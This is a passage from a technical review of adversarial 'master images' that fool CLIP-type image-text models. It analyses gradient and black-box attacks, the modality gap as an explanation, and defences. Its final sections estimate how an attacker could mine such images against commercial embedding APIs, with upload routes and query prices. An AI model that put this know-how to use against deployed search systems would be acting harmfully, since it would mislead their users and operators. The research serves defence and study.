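| *The Scream* | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| *Guernica* | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| *The Kiss* | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| *Girl with a Pearl Earring* | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| *The Birth of Venus* | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| *Las Meninas* | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| *Creation of Adam* | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

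On average, the SGD image outscores the paintings by 0.25, the PGD image by 0.17 and the LVE image by 0.04. LVE, which works without gradients, scored 558,000 candidates, while SGD took 1,000 steps. LVE therefore tried several hundred times as many images as SGD and got about a sixth of the lead. The gap would be wider against the best gradient result, an image by Chen and colleagues that averages nearly 0.66 on such titles, twice the LVE average.

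LVE's image outscores the original painting for nine titles and ties for the tenth, *Las Meninas*, where both score 0.33. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, the image could be ahead or behind by nearly 0.01. Freiberger and colleagues write that all their mined images score above 0.33 and therefore beat the original painting for every title. However, LVE's image scores only 0.32 for *The Kiss*, although that is enough to beat Klimt's painting.

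The near miss follows from the objective. The search raises the lowest score, whatever the genuine painting scores, so it brought nine titles to almost the same level. That was 0.06 more than it needed for *The Scream* and barely enough for *Las Meninas*. An attacker who has copies of the paintings could maximise the smallest lead instead,

$$\min_k\,\big[s(x,c_k)-s(x_k,c_k)\big].$$

If the average score stayed the same, an even spread would give a lead of about 0.04 on every title.

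A single image per method is weak evidence for differences this small. The gap between 0.33 and 0.54 is probably too large to be luck, but another LVE run might clearly beat *Las Meninas* or clearly lose to it. Results from searches without gradients can vary a lot. The 100 hubs that Zhang and colleagues built for ImageBind with queries reached the top ten for 15.2% of captions on average, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points. Chen and colleagues list "reproduced" scores for SGD, LVE and PGD beside their own, which could mean that they reran the searches or copied the numbers.

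### Twenty-five classes

For the ImageNet comparison, Freiberger's group used ViT-L/14, a version of the same model that takes smaller images. They chose 25 classes at random, each with 50 photographs in the validation set, for a total of 1,250. The percentage of outperformed images (POI) was 99.92% for SGD, 99.76% for PGD and 97.92% for LVE, which means that SGD failed to beat 1 photograph, PGD 3 and LVE 26.

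These percentages make the methods look more alike than they are, because POI stops rising once an image outscores the best genuine photograph. If we apply the same measure to the ten paintings, SGD and PGD both get 100% and LVE gets 90% or 100%, although their average scores are 0.54, 0.46 and 0.33 respectively. Suppose the scores of genuine photographs of some class are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.025. An image that scores 0.30 then beats 97.7% of them, and one that scores 0.35 beats 99.997%. Increasing the score further barely changes POI, but it gives the attacker more margin against compression, cropping or a stronger competitor.

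POI can also overstate success in a search engine, where a single higher-scoring photograph keeps the fooling image out of first place. The 26 photographs that LVE failed to beat could all belong to one class, in which case its image would come first for the other 24 class names, or they could be spread over many classes, in which case it would come first for fewer. Freiberger and colleagues say that the LVE image beat every photograph in most classes, so it would come first for between 13 and 24 of the 25 names, provided that no photograph from a different class scores higher. The number is 24 for SGD and 22 to 24 for PGD.

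### Captions outside the target list

Freiberger and colleagues then scored the same three images against the 975 ImageNet classes that they hadn't targeted.

| Method | POI, 25 targeted classes | POI, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| PGD | 99.76% | 88.63% |
| LVE | 97.92% | 74.02% |

The black-box image is about 2 points behind on its targets and 13 to 15 points behind on new captions. Its scores fell only a little, from about 0.30 for the targeted labels to an average of about 0.27 for the others, but this lowered its POI by 24 points because so many genuine photographs score in that range.

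The SGD image must have lost more. An image that scored 0.30 for all the new labels would beat about 98% of the photographs, if those photographs score like the ones in the targeted classes. The SGD image beat 87.3%, so it probably scores below 0.30 for many new labels, even though it did better than the LVE image on the targets. Much of what the gradients add therefore seems to be specific to the captions in the objective. The average doesn't show whether the loss is spread evenly or comes from about 120 classes on which the image fails completely. With one image per method, the small advantage of PGD over SGD means little.

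Freiberger and colleagues suggest that the images carry over to new labels because the labels are related. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so 25 classes chosen at random will have many relatives among the other 975. Their evidence is the test in which images aimed at half of the terms under a noun such as "dog" carried over to the other half.

The test lacks a control. If the image aimed at dogs scores nearly as well for vegetables and trumpets, relatedness isn't the reason. A simpler explanation would be that all captions share a component that the image aligns with, as the centroid argument predicts. The caption "Random noise image" in the painting experiment supports this. No search targeted it, yet the PGD image, which looks like a picture overlaid with odd patterns, scores 0.22 for it, while the ten paintings score between 0.12 and 0.18.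 (The SGD and LVE images score 0.24 and 0.27, but they look like noise, so the caption partly fits them.) Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Zhang's hubs also carried over much better to captions similar to the ones used to build them.

Longer target lists reduce the score only slowly. For all three methods, the average dipped when the list grew from 25 to 50 classes, rose slightly at 75 and fell slightly at 100. Freiberger and colleagues again attribute this stability to relatedness. If all three methods used the same random lists, the average may have risen at 75 because the list of 50 contained harder classes.

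The study's only experiment with repeated runs was also the only one to go beyond 100 classes, and it used only PGD. The images aimed at all 1,000 classes matched or beat most genuine photographs, but they may not be much better than an image aimed at 25 classes, which already beat 88.63% of the photographs in the other 975. Nobody has published an LVE image for more than 100 classes.

### Other models

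To test whether other models have the same weakness, Freiberger and colleagues mined new PGD images on BLIP, SigLIP and CLIP-RN50x64, using lists of 25 to 100 classes. BLIP is also trained to write captions, and SigLIP scores each image-caption pair separately instead of making captions compete. On both, the mined images scored well above the genuine photographs. On CLIP-RN50x64, whose image encoder is a large ResNet, they only matched the average photograph. An image at that level beats roughly half of the genuine photographs, far fewer than 99.76%.

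The attack used each model's gradients, so these results don't show how well LVE would do on the same models. LVE could well fail on the ResNet, because it scored lower than PGD wherever Freiberger's group compared them, and PGD had no margin on this model. But being a ResNet doesn't make a model safe, since hubs built with gradients were highly successful on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50. The published LVE scores come from only two closely related versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and neither is a production model with hidden weights.

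### Blurring part of the image

A mined image may have to survive some damage before a system scores it. Freiberger and colleagues tested this on the painting images by heavily blurring a 75-by-75-pixel square, or 5% of the picture. They moved the square across the image two pixels at a time and recorded the score for each title at every position.

The scores of the mined images fell by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever the blurred square was placed. Scores for the genuine paintings changed less, and rose or fell depending on which part was blurred. Freiberger's group think that CLIP is robust to blur in photographs because it was trained on so many varied pictures, but that this robustness doesn't extend to noise and adversarial patterns.

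The LVE image's scores fell the least, but they also had the smallest margin over the paintings' scores. A loss of just 0.1 would lower them to about 0.23 for most titles, and every painting would then score higher for its own title. The SGD image could lose 0.2 and still score 0.34, just above the best painting. The PGD image would still fool the model after a loss of 0.1, but not after a loss of 0.2. So the LVE image may keep the largest share of its score and still be the first to stop fooling the model. Freiberger and colleagues give no separate figures for it, so we can't tell how small its losses were.

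Removing colour does similar damage. Chen and colleagues converted images from SGD, LVE, PGD and their own method to greyscale, and the scores of all four dropped markedly.

### Is it the gradient, the decoder or the budget?

LVE's lower scores may come from the missing gradients, the decoder's limits, or stopping after a fixed number of generations. The experiment by Freiberger and colleagues can't separate these causes, because SGD and LVE differ in all three respects.

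The lack of gradients is a problem because the query budget is limited. A search without gradients makes slower progress, but with unlimited queries it could in principle get about as far as gradient descent in the same space. More queries would not overcome the decoder's limits, because the search can only find images that the decoder can produce.

The decoder turns 7,056 numbers into 338,688 colour values, 48 times as many. If the directions in which it can change an image had no special relation to the gradient, the best step within them would gain $1/\sqrt{48}$, or about 14%, of what an unrestricted gradient step of the same length would gain. A random step within them typically gains or loses only $1/\sqrt{7056}$, or 1.2%, of what that best step gains. By this rough estimate, lacking the gradient reduces the gain per step far more than the decoder does. The estimate doesn't predict the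 final score, because extra steps can make up for slow progress.

Freiberger's group publish no curve of the score over the run, so it is also unclear whether the search was still improving when it stopped. If the score had been flat for the last 10,000 generations, a larger budget would hardly help. On the smooth, bowl-shaped function in Hansen's tutorial, 558,000 images would be enough to halve the distance to the optimum 28 times, so the search would have finished long before then. The lowest of ten CLIP scores is much harder to optimize, with a crease wherever two captions tie for the lowest score.

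CMA-ES itself may be part of the problem. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), which evolves faces in a generator's latent space, notes that CMA-ES performs much worse in high dimensions. It instead uses LM-MA-ES, a variant that stores far less information about the shape of the distribution it samples from. The variant's computing time and storage grow with $n\log n$ instead of $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of values being optimised. For 7,056 values, that is roughly 60,000 instead of 50 million, before constant factors. As with other simpler optimisers, the variant may reduce computing time but not the number of queries.

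The experiment that would separate the causes is gradient descent in the same latent space. The attacker would start with random latent numbers $h$, decode them into an image $x=D(h)$, find the title with the lowest score, and follow the gradient back through CLIP and then through the decoder:

$$\nabla_h\,s(D(h),c_{\min})=J_D(h)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_x s(x,c_{\min}).$$

Here $J_D(h)$ is a huge table of how much each colour value changes when each latent number changes slightly. An ordinary backward pass computes the product without storing the table.

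Taking gradient steps on the inputs of an image generator is an old technique. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes a method that does this with a generator's 4,096 input numbers to find a picture that strongly activates one chosen unit of a classifier, such as the one for "candle". The results looked much better than those from changing pixels directly. The method also adds a penalty on the input numbers, which a fair comparison with LVE would have to leave out because LVE had none.

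The first version of the work on CLIPMasterPrints mentions gradient descent in a generator's latent space, but the final version reports no scores for it. The middle row of the comparison is therefore empty:

| Search | Gradients | Numbers adjusted | Lowest score over the ten titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pixels | yes | 338,688 | 0.54 |
| Gradient descent on latent numbers | yes | 7,056 | not reported |
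| CMA-ES on latent numbers | no | 7,056 | 0.32 |

If the missing score were 0.50, the decoder would account for only 0.04 of the deficit, and most of the rest would come from searching without gradients on a limited query budget. An attacker willing to make more queries could then expect to do much better than LVE did. If the score were 0.35, the decoder would be the main limitation, and the attacker should look for a different generator instead of making more queries. Both methods should run from the same ten or so random starts, and CMA-ES should also run once for ten times as long, with the lowest score recorded throughout.

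A check that takes less compute would be to compress the finished SGD image with the autoencoder, decode it and score the result. A score still around 0.5 would show that the decoder can produce successful images. A low score would be less informative, since the decoder might still be able to produce a different image that works equally well.

### Why LVE succeeded where query-built hubs nearly failed

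LVE beat 97.92% of genuine photographs without gradients. The hubs that Zhang and colleagues built with queries came first for 0.7% to 5.0% of captions. Both attacks saw only the model's outputs, but they had little else in common:

| | LVE image, 25 classes | Query-built hub |
|---|---|---|
| Images scored | 1.4 million | up to 100,000 |
| Largest change to any pixel value | no limit | 16 out of 255 |
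| Captions in the objective | 25 | 100 |
| Captions in the test | the same 25 | 25,000 |
| Success means beating | one genuine photograph at a time | all 5,000 photographs at once |

The measure of success makes a big difference. On ImageBind, the median rank of a hub averaged about 120 in a gallery of 5,000 photographs, so for a typical caption it outscored more than 97% of the gallery. This figure isn't directly comparable to LVE's 97.92%, because most of the photographs the hub outscored had nothing to do with the caption, while POI counts only genuine matches.

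We can put an upper limit on how often the hub outscores the right photograph for a caption, which is a measure closer to POI. The hub can do this only if it is in the top ten or the right photograph is outside it. On ImageBind, the hub was in the top ten for 15.2% of captions and the right photograph was outside it for 19.0%, so the hub outscored the right photograph for at most 34.2% of captions. For the similar ViT version of OpenCLIP, the limit is 34.6%.

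The fairest LVE figure to set beside this is the 74.02% on labels that it hadn't targeted, because nearly all of the hub's test captions were new to it as well. So a different measure and new captions explain part of the contrast, but the LVE image still did at least twice as well. (The comparison is loose, because a caption that describes a whole scene may be harder to match than a class name.)

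The pixel limit probably accounts for some of the rest, but only together with the missing gradients. Strong images exist within such limits. PGD scored 0.45 or more for every title while changing no pixel value by more than 15, and hubs built with gradients under a limit of 16 came first for 85.1% of captions. A search without gradients has more trouble finding these images than finding a strong image with no limit. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants to spoil the results, and doesn't care how the image looks, can make the attack stronger by dropping the limit. They didn't test this with queries.

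LVE was also allowed 14 times as many queries. After 100,000 images it had completed about 3,600 of its 50,000 generations, and its score at that point is unpublished. LVE also searched by adjusting latent numbers, whereas the hubs came from changing random squares of pixels. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers could run LVE against the same 100 captions, stop it at 100,000 images and add the result to Zhang's gallery. They could then give the Square Attack 1.4 million queries, once with the pixel limit and once without it.

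## Does the modality gap explain these images?

All these searches rely on the same weakness: CLIP gives genuine photographs such low scores that another image can beat them. Freiberger and colleagues trace this to the modality gap between image and text embeddings. Their argument goes like this:

1. Because of the gap, CLIP can't bring a natural image's embedding close to that of its caption, so even a good match scores only about 0.3.
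2. The limit applies to natural images. An off-manifold image, meaning one outside the region that natural images occupy, may get closer to the captions.
3. A search that can leave the natural images behind may therefore find one image that beats the genuine matches for many captions.
4. If so, moving the two regions closer together should weaken the attack.

The second premise has good support. The illusions made for ImageBind reached a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a single caption, so small pixel changes can move an image's embedding almost all the way across the gap.

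Freiberger and colleagues found that a photograph altered by PGD still looks much like the original, but the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is only 0.29. They conclude that the altered image has left the region of natural images. The embedding did move a long way, but it may have moved to where other photographs are. When Liang and colleagues compared 5,000 photographs in a CLIP image encoder, the average cosine similarity between two of them was 0.47 and the lowest was 0.05. A better test would be to measure the distance from the altered image's embedding to the nearest photograph's.

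The first premise conflates two kinds of gap. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) call the separation between the centres of the two regions the global gap, and the separation between one image and its own caption a local gap. Low scores for genuine matches come from local gaps, but the experiment that tests the argument changes the global gap. The two gaps would be the same only if every image differed from its caption by the same vector.

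### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues explain the gap in three steps. First, a deep network squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, even before training. In a ResNet with random weights, the embeddings of pairs of inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The non-linear steps between layers seem to cause this, because networks without them showed little of the effect. Second, different random weights produce different cones. Initialising one model 25 times gave 25 distinct cones for the same data, so CLIP's two encoders start with different cones. Third, training with the contrastive loss keeps the two cones apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature.

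Other researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* lists several proposed causes, including too little training, mismatched pairs in the data, and captions that carry less information than their images.

Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from numerical examples with only a few pairs, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removes several of the suspected causes, including the separate cones at the start. A gap remained after training, so the researchers attribute the gap to contrastive training itself.

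Chowers and colleagues describe how training could preserve a gap. The loss pulls each caption towards its own image and pushes it away from the others. If a tight cluster of captions is far from the cluster of images, the push is stronger than the pull for the captions nearest the images, so they move away. The pull is stronger for the captions furthest from the images, so they move closer. This flattens the cluster until all captions have the same position along the line between the clusters. The forces along that line then cancel out, and training aligns the pairs only in the other directions. This leaves a constant gap at right angles to the differences between captions and to the differences between images.

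The proof assumes that the clusters start tight and far apart, which the researchers confirmed for randomly initialised CLIP models. It also assumes that the pushes and pulls stay balanced for every item later in training, which held approximately in their simulations.

If this account is right, all photographs have nearly the same position along the gap. Training would then do little to constrain CLIP's behavior on an image that falls between the two regions, because no training images are there.

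### Moving the centres together

Let $m_I$ be the average of the image embeddings and $m_T$ the average of the text embeddings, all scaled to length 1 beforehand. The gap vector points from the texts to the images:

$$\Delta=m_I-m_T.$$

To narrow the gap, Liang and colleagues move every image embedding $u$ and every text embedding $t$ towards the other side,

$$u'=u-\lambda\Delta,\qquad t'=t+\lambda\Delta,$$

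and scale the results back to length 1. (The rescaling doesn't affect the CLIP score, because a cosine ignores length.) Before rescaling, the distance between the centres shrinks to $1-2\lambda$ times its original value. The centres meet at $\lambda=0.5$, and half the gap remains at $\lambda=0.25$.

Freiberger and colleagues used 0.25, which they chose to preserve the model's accuracy. They computed the centres from ImageNet's training photographs and labels. They then tested their old fooling images on the shifted model, mined new ones on it, and tested the new ones on both models. The results are percentages of outperformed images (POI) for the 25 ImageNet classes:

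| Method | Old image, original model | Old image, shifted model | New image, shifted model | New image, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% | 76.64% |
| LVE | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% | 48.56% |
| PGD | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% | 52.88% |

The collapse of the old images may be weaker evidence than it seems, because a simplified calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose the gap is 0.82 long, as Liang and colleagues measured, with all photographs at +0.41 along its direction and all captions at −0.41. This direction then contributes 0.41 × (−0.41), or about −0.17, to the score of every genuine pair. The shift moves the positions to +0.205 and −0.205, which changes the contribution to about −0.04 and raises the score of every genuine pair by about 0.13.

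A fooling image halfway across the gap starts at position 0 along it. The shift moves the image to −0.205, the same position as the captions, which raises its score by only 0.04. After the shift and rescaling, a photograph's score rises from 0.25 to 0.43, while a fooling image's score rises from 0.30 to 0.36, so the photograph now scores higher.

If the fooling images had been at the same position along the gap as the photographs, the shift would have raised both sets of scores equally, and the fooling images would still have scored higher. Their scores collapsed, which suggests that these images had moved along the gap. This doesn't show that an attacker needs to exploit the gap, because nobody had optimised the images for the shifted model.

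The fair test is whether new fooling images can still be mined once the gap is narrower, and they can. The SGD image outscored about 790 of the 1,250 genuine photographs. Compared with the original attack, POI fell by 37 points for SGD, 55 for PGD and 59 for LVE. These drops are large, but they support only a partial role for the gap. The remaining success may be due to the half of the gap that remains or to something else, and we can't distinguish these explanations with a single value of $\lambda$.

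The last column gives some further support to the gap explanation. The share of photographs that each new image beat was 8 to 13 percentage points higher on the original model than on the shifted one, even though the search had optimised the image for the shifted one. So the original model's wider gap helped these images.

Freiberger and colleagues also consider it significant that Liang's group devised the shift to study the gap, not to stop attacks. But a method's purpose is weak evidence about why it works. A more useful control would be to shift the embeddings by the same distance in a different direction and mine for fooling images again.

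The simplified calculation also suggests why the effect should be partial. If captions have an average similarity of 0.5, a fooling image can average at most 0.71 across a long list of captions, while a typical genuine match scores 0.30. Closing half the gap changes these scores to 0.65 and 0.49, and closing all of it changes them to 0.63 and 0.56. The fooling image's maximum advantage therefore shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17 and then to 0.07. Some advantage remains because captions also resemble each other in directions unrelated to the gap. If their average similarity were only 0.2, closing half the gap would be enough to eliminate it.

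In this example, genuine matches would score only 0.56 even if the image and text centres coincided, so the global gap accounts for only part of their low scores. The rest comes from differences between individual images and their captions.

### Text queries and image queries

If the gap helps an attacker, an adversarial hub should do worse when users search with a picture instead of text, because the queries and the gallery are then on the same side of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the CUB-200 bird photographs. The gallery held one photograph for each of 200 species, and another 5,724 photographs served as queries.

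| Model | Hub first, text queries | Hub first, image queries | Hub in top ten, image queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 84.4% | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from embeddings clustering by type. In ImageBind, two random texts have an average cosine similarity of 0.219 and two random images 0.292, while a random image and a random text average 0.014. A similarity high enough to outrank every photograph for a text query may therefore be too low to outrank them for an image query.

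From their figures, the squared distance between the two centres is about 0.292 + 0.219 − 2 × 0.014 = 0.483, so the gap is about 0.69.

The comparison is consistent with the gap explanation, but the gallery changed as well as the type of query. The text queries were run against 5,000 varied MS COCO photographs instead of 200 photographs of birds. The small size of the bird gallery makes the top-ten figures look worse than they are, because ten places are 5% of it. To come first in that gallery, a hub also has to rank above other photographs of the same species, which may resemble the query very closely.

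Strong genuine matches would protect image search from hubs, whatever caused the low scores between images and texts. The result therefore supports the claim that hubs exploit weak genuine matches, but it is weaker evidence that the modality gap causes that weakness.

### What else changes when the gap closes

Chowers and colleagues give a different reason to expect a narrower gap to help. They define robustness as the probability that a query keeps its nearest match after random noise is added to the embeddings being searched. When an image is compared with two captions, a slight movement of the captions tilts the boundary between them. This tilt shifts the boundary more near a distant image than near a close one. Moving the image closer to the captions therefore reduces the effect of the tilt without changing the image's distance from the original boundary.

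Their proof assumes that the gap is perpendicular to the differences between embeddings within each region, and that the noise averages zero and is uncorrelated and equally strong in all directions. Under the first assumption, moving one whole region along the gap doesn't change any nearest match, so accuracy without noise stays the same. Real gaps are only approximately perpendicular, so the researchers first remove the part of the gap vector that isn't, then move the embeddings being searched towards the other region's centre.

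They tried this on several CLIP-type models. When they added random noise to the text embeddings, closing the gap made the models more robust at both image classification and multiple-choice questions about images, and widening it made them less robust. Closing the gap also helped when they stored the embeddings at lower precision. Finally, they reworded the answers to the questions. This changed the embeddings in ways that violated the conditions of the proof, because the changes were strongly correlated and didn't average zero, but closing the gap still improved accuracy.

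None of these tests involves an attacker. Random noise is spread across all directions, while PGD searches for the most damaging one. The guarantee about nearest matches doesn't cover fooling images either, because it assumes that everything in a region has the same position along the gap. An image that has moved partway across the gap breaks this assumption, so a shift can change its rank among the photographs without changing the order of the photographs themselves, as happened to the old images on the shifted model.

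The effect of closing the gap also depends on the method. Sharma and Saxena (2026) compared four methods on CLIP and SigLIP models in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*. Across 23 combinations of model and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the centres. The first three methods below act only on that direction. "Mixed search" ranks images and texts in a single list, and the two search measures run from 0 to 1.

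| Change to the embeddings | Classification accuracy | Ordinary search | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average position along the gap | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.13 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each region's whole centre and rescale | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

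Sharma and Saxena conclude that the gap's effect depends on the task. In mixed search, its direction sorts results by type, so other texts rank above the image that a text query describes. In classification, captions have slightly different positions along the gap, so moving the image along it favours some labels over others. Subtracting the average position changed 27% of the predicted labels, but accuracy fell by only 2 points because many of the changes were corrections.

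This partly explains why Chowers and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. Before moving anything, they removed the part of the gap vector along which captions differ. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* mentions that performance could suffer in two earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training.

Freiberger and colleagues tested only one kind of shift at one strength, and closing the gap another way could give a different result for fooling images. Even with equal centres, the image and text regions may not overlap. After Sharma and Saxena subtracted the whole centres, they could still tell images from texts by the distribution of their embeddings in 21 of the 23 combinations.

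### Too many images that fit

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't involve the modality gap. They argue that a network accepts a vastly larger set of images as examples of a concept than people do. If the set for "cat" spreads through nearly the whole space of possible images, every image is close to a member of it, so a small change can turn any image into one the network accepts as a cat.

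To test this on CLIP, they used the ViT-B/32 version, whose input consists of 150,528 colour values. They started from images of random noise and ran gradient ascent until each scored at least 0.6 for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". This is about twice the score of a genuine match. They then measured how many directions the finished images varied in. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

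$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2},$$

where $v_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th direction. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 20.

The value of $d$ was over 135,000 for CLIP's images and about 20 for real photographs of the same scenes. The finished images all looked like noise. A caption of random letters gave about the same $d$ as the meaningful captions, so the size of the set doesn't seem to depend on whether the caption means anything.

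The random starting images already vary in every direction, so a high value in this comparison mainly shows that the search didn't have to bring them together. This supports the claim that a high-scoring image lies near almost any starting point. But the value of 20 describes only a collection of photographs, and people would also recognise a bedroom in drawings and damaged pictures.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 image classifiers that differ in how well they resist small perturbations. The more resistant classifiers accepted sets of lower dimension, and random noise was further from those sets. Even in the most resistant classifiers, the dimension $d$ was around 250, compared with about 10 for photographs of the same classes. Images sampled from a classifier's set became recognisable, for instance as a horse or a deer, only for the lowest-dimensional classes of the most resistant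 classifiers. This is a correlation, and the training that makes a classifier resistant could cause both effects.

These classifiers have no text embeddings and therefore no modality gap. The same is true of AlexNet, for which Nguyen and colleagues evolved their fooling images. So fooling images for a single class don't require a gap.

Fooling master images are harder to explain this way, because they have to belong to many sets at once. Two sets can each spread through almost the whole space without sharing any images. For ten captions with an average pairwise similarity of 0.2, no image can reach a threshold of 0.6 on all of them, because its average score can be at most 0.53. The CLIP experiment used one caption at a time, so it doesn't show how much the sets overlap at lower thresholds.

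The two explanations may therefore account for different results. The size of the accepted sets could explain why a search reaches almost any target embedding from almost any picture, while the positions of the captions and photographs could explain why one embedding beats the genuine matches for many captions. The shift experiment is consistent with this. It leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the encoder can still produce the same variety of embeddings before the shift, yet the new images did much worse than the originals.

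### How to tell the explanations apart

The easiest experiment would extend the one by Freiberger and colleagues. Researchers would mine new images at several values of $\lambda$, from a widened gap to centres that meet. They would repeat the runs at each value, use the same number of steps throughout, and report the lead over genuine photographs as well as POI. If the gap is the main cause, the lead should shrink steadily and nearly vanish when the centres meet. If it levels off well before that, something else matters more. Shifts of the same length in other directions would show whether the direction of the shift matters.

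Recording where each fooling image lies along the gap would also help, and it takes one dot product per image. An image that fools CLIP but still lies on the photographs' side of the gap would be evidence against the gap explanation.

A stronger test would compare two trained models, one with a small modality gap and an ordinary image encoder, and the other with an ordinary gap and an encoder trained to resist small perturbations. The second encoder should accept a lower-dimensional set of images. If Freiberger's explanation is right, the first model should resist fooling master images better. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, the second should. The models would need similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, because a model that ranks genuine matches badly is easier to fool regardless of its geometry.

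## Why black-box mining matters for deployed systems

Amazon and Google sell models that, like CLIP, embed images and text in one space, and they keep the weights secret. Secret weights don't protect an image search engine built on one of these models if an attacker can add an image to the gallery, obtain outputs that guide the mining, afford the queries, and gain something from success.

Three experiments have each tested part of this, but none used queries to a commercial model to find one image that matches many captions. Freiberger and colleagues mined master images without gradients, but on public models. In their study of illusions, Zhang and colleagues fooled Titan, an Amazon model whose weights are not public, but with only one caption per image. In their study of hubs, Zhang and colleagues attacked an example application from the database company Pinecone, but they made the hub on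 a public model and searched with pictures instead of text.

### Getting an image into the gallery

The easiest targets are image collections that strangers can add to, such as social media posts and product listings. Freiberger's group point out that an attacker may only have to upload the image through a web form or put it online, where a search engine's crawler will find it. Adding an image to a museum's catalogue or a company's internal archive is much harder.

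The attacker doesn't need to see the rest of the gallery, because the objective uses only the captions. The same image can therefore work in any gallery that uses the same model. A commercial provider sells one model to many customers, so a master image mined on Titan would expose every customer who uses the standard version and accepts uploads.

Customers who fine-tune Titan may be safer. They can train it on 1,000 to 500,000 image-text pairs, according to AWS's documentation, *Amazon Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1 model*. An outsider can query the standard version but presumably not a customer's fine-tuned version. Illusions made on CLIP's relatives fooled a partly trained AudioCLIP but failed on the final version, so enough fine-tuning might break the attack, although nobody in these studies tested this on Titan.

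Human moderators are another obstacle, especially for black-box mining, because the image found by latent variable evolution (LVE) looks like noise. Freiberger and colleagues reply that many uploads are never checked by a person, and that a well-chosen photograph can hide the patterns left by projected gradient descent (PGD). But an attacker who can only query the model can't use PGD, because it needs gradients. The LVE image works only if nobody looks at it, and users would complain about a picture of noise once it started to rank first for popular searches.

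### What the hidden models return

Amazon released Titan Multimodal Embeddings in 2023. Its newer model, Nova Multimodal Embeddings, also handles video, sound and documents (AWS, *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, 2025). Google's equivalent is Gemini Embedding 2, which Google recommends for search across different types of data (*Gemini Embedding 2 model*). LLM Reference, a site that tracks models and prices, dates Gemini Embedding 2's general release to April 2026.

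| Model | What it returns for an image |
|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Multimodal Embeddings | a vector of 1,024, 384 or 256 numbers |
| Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings | a vector, with a choice of lengths |
| Google Gemini Embedding 2 | a vector of 128 to 3,072 numbers |

Vectors are the most useful output short of the weights, because each candidate image takes one query however long the list of captions is.

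These vectors help only if the target uses the same model, and an outsider may not know which model that is. Sometimes the information is public, as when Zhang's group names the retailer Wayfair as a user of Google's Vertex AI embeddings. In other cases the attacker has to guess. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* mentions that embeddings power many of the company's own products, but an outsider can't tell from this whether those products use the model Google sells. If a company trains its own model and sells no access to it, the attacker has only the results on its search page.

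### What the queries cost

In the illusions study, Zhang and colleagues paid $0.00006 per image for Titan. An answer on Amazon's support forum (AWS re:Post's *amazon titan multimodal embeddings g1 model token usage bedrock*) confirms that the rate is the same for images of any size. They also quoted a price of $0.0025 per image for a Google embedding model, about 42 times as much. The table applies both prices to the searches described earlier.

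| Search | Images scored | At $0.00006 each | At $0.0025 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub by Square Attack | 100,000 | $6 | $250 |
| LVE, ten painting titles | 558,000 | $33 | $1,395 |
| LVE, 25 ImageNet classes | 1.4 million | $84 | $3,500 |

Amazon charges the same $0.00006 per image for its newer model, according to Future AGI's price page *Amazon Nova 2 Multimodal Embeddings v1.0*, last checked in May 2026. The two LVE searches would therefore still cost $33 and $84. The attacker doesn't need a contract either, since AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* lists a standard tier with no commitment.

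For Gemini Embedding 2, LLM Reference lists $0.20 per million input tokens and no separate price for images. At that rate, an image that counted as 300 tokens would cost the same as on Titan. If each image used all 8,192 tokens the model accepts at a time, it would cost about $0.0016, and the two LVE searches would cost about $914 and $2,294. These are upper limits unless Google charges more for image tokens than for text tokens.

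CloudPrice's *amazon titan 1 embed image* lists a batch rate of $0.00003 per image, half the normal price, for customers who submit many images together and collect the results later. The discount is of little use for LVE because its generations have to run in sequence. If each batch took ten minutes, the 18,000 generations for the painting titles would take 125 days.

Batches would suit a different approach, called model extraction, in which the attacker trains a copy of a model from its outputs. Zhang's group note that this is sometimes possible. Buying Titan's vectors for a million ordinary photographs would cost $30 in batches. The attacker could train a network to reproduce those vectors and then run gradient descent on it. But images that fool the copy may not fool Titan, and neither of Zhang's studies tested whether they do.

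The low prices also depend on an efficient search. Measuring the gradient one colour value at a time for 1,000 steps would take 677 million queries and cost about $40,600, even on Titan.

### The price of a search is not the price of success

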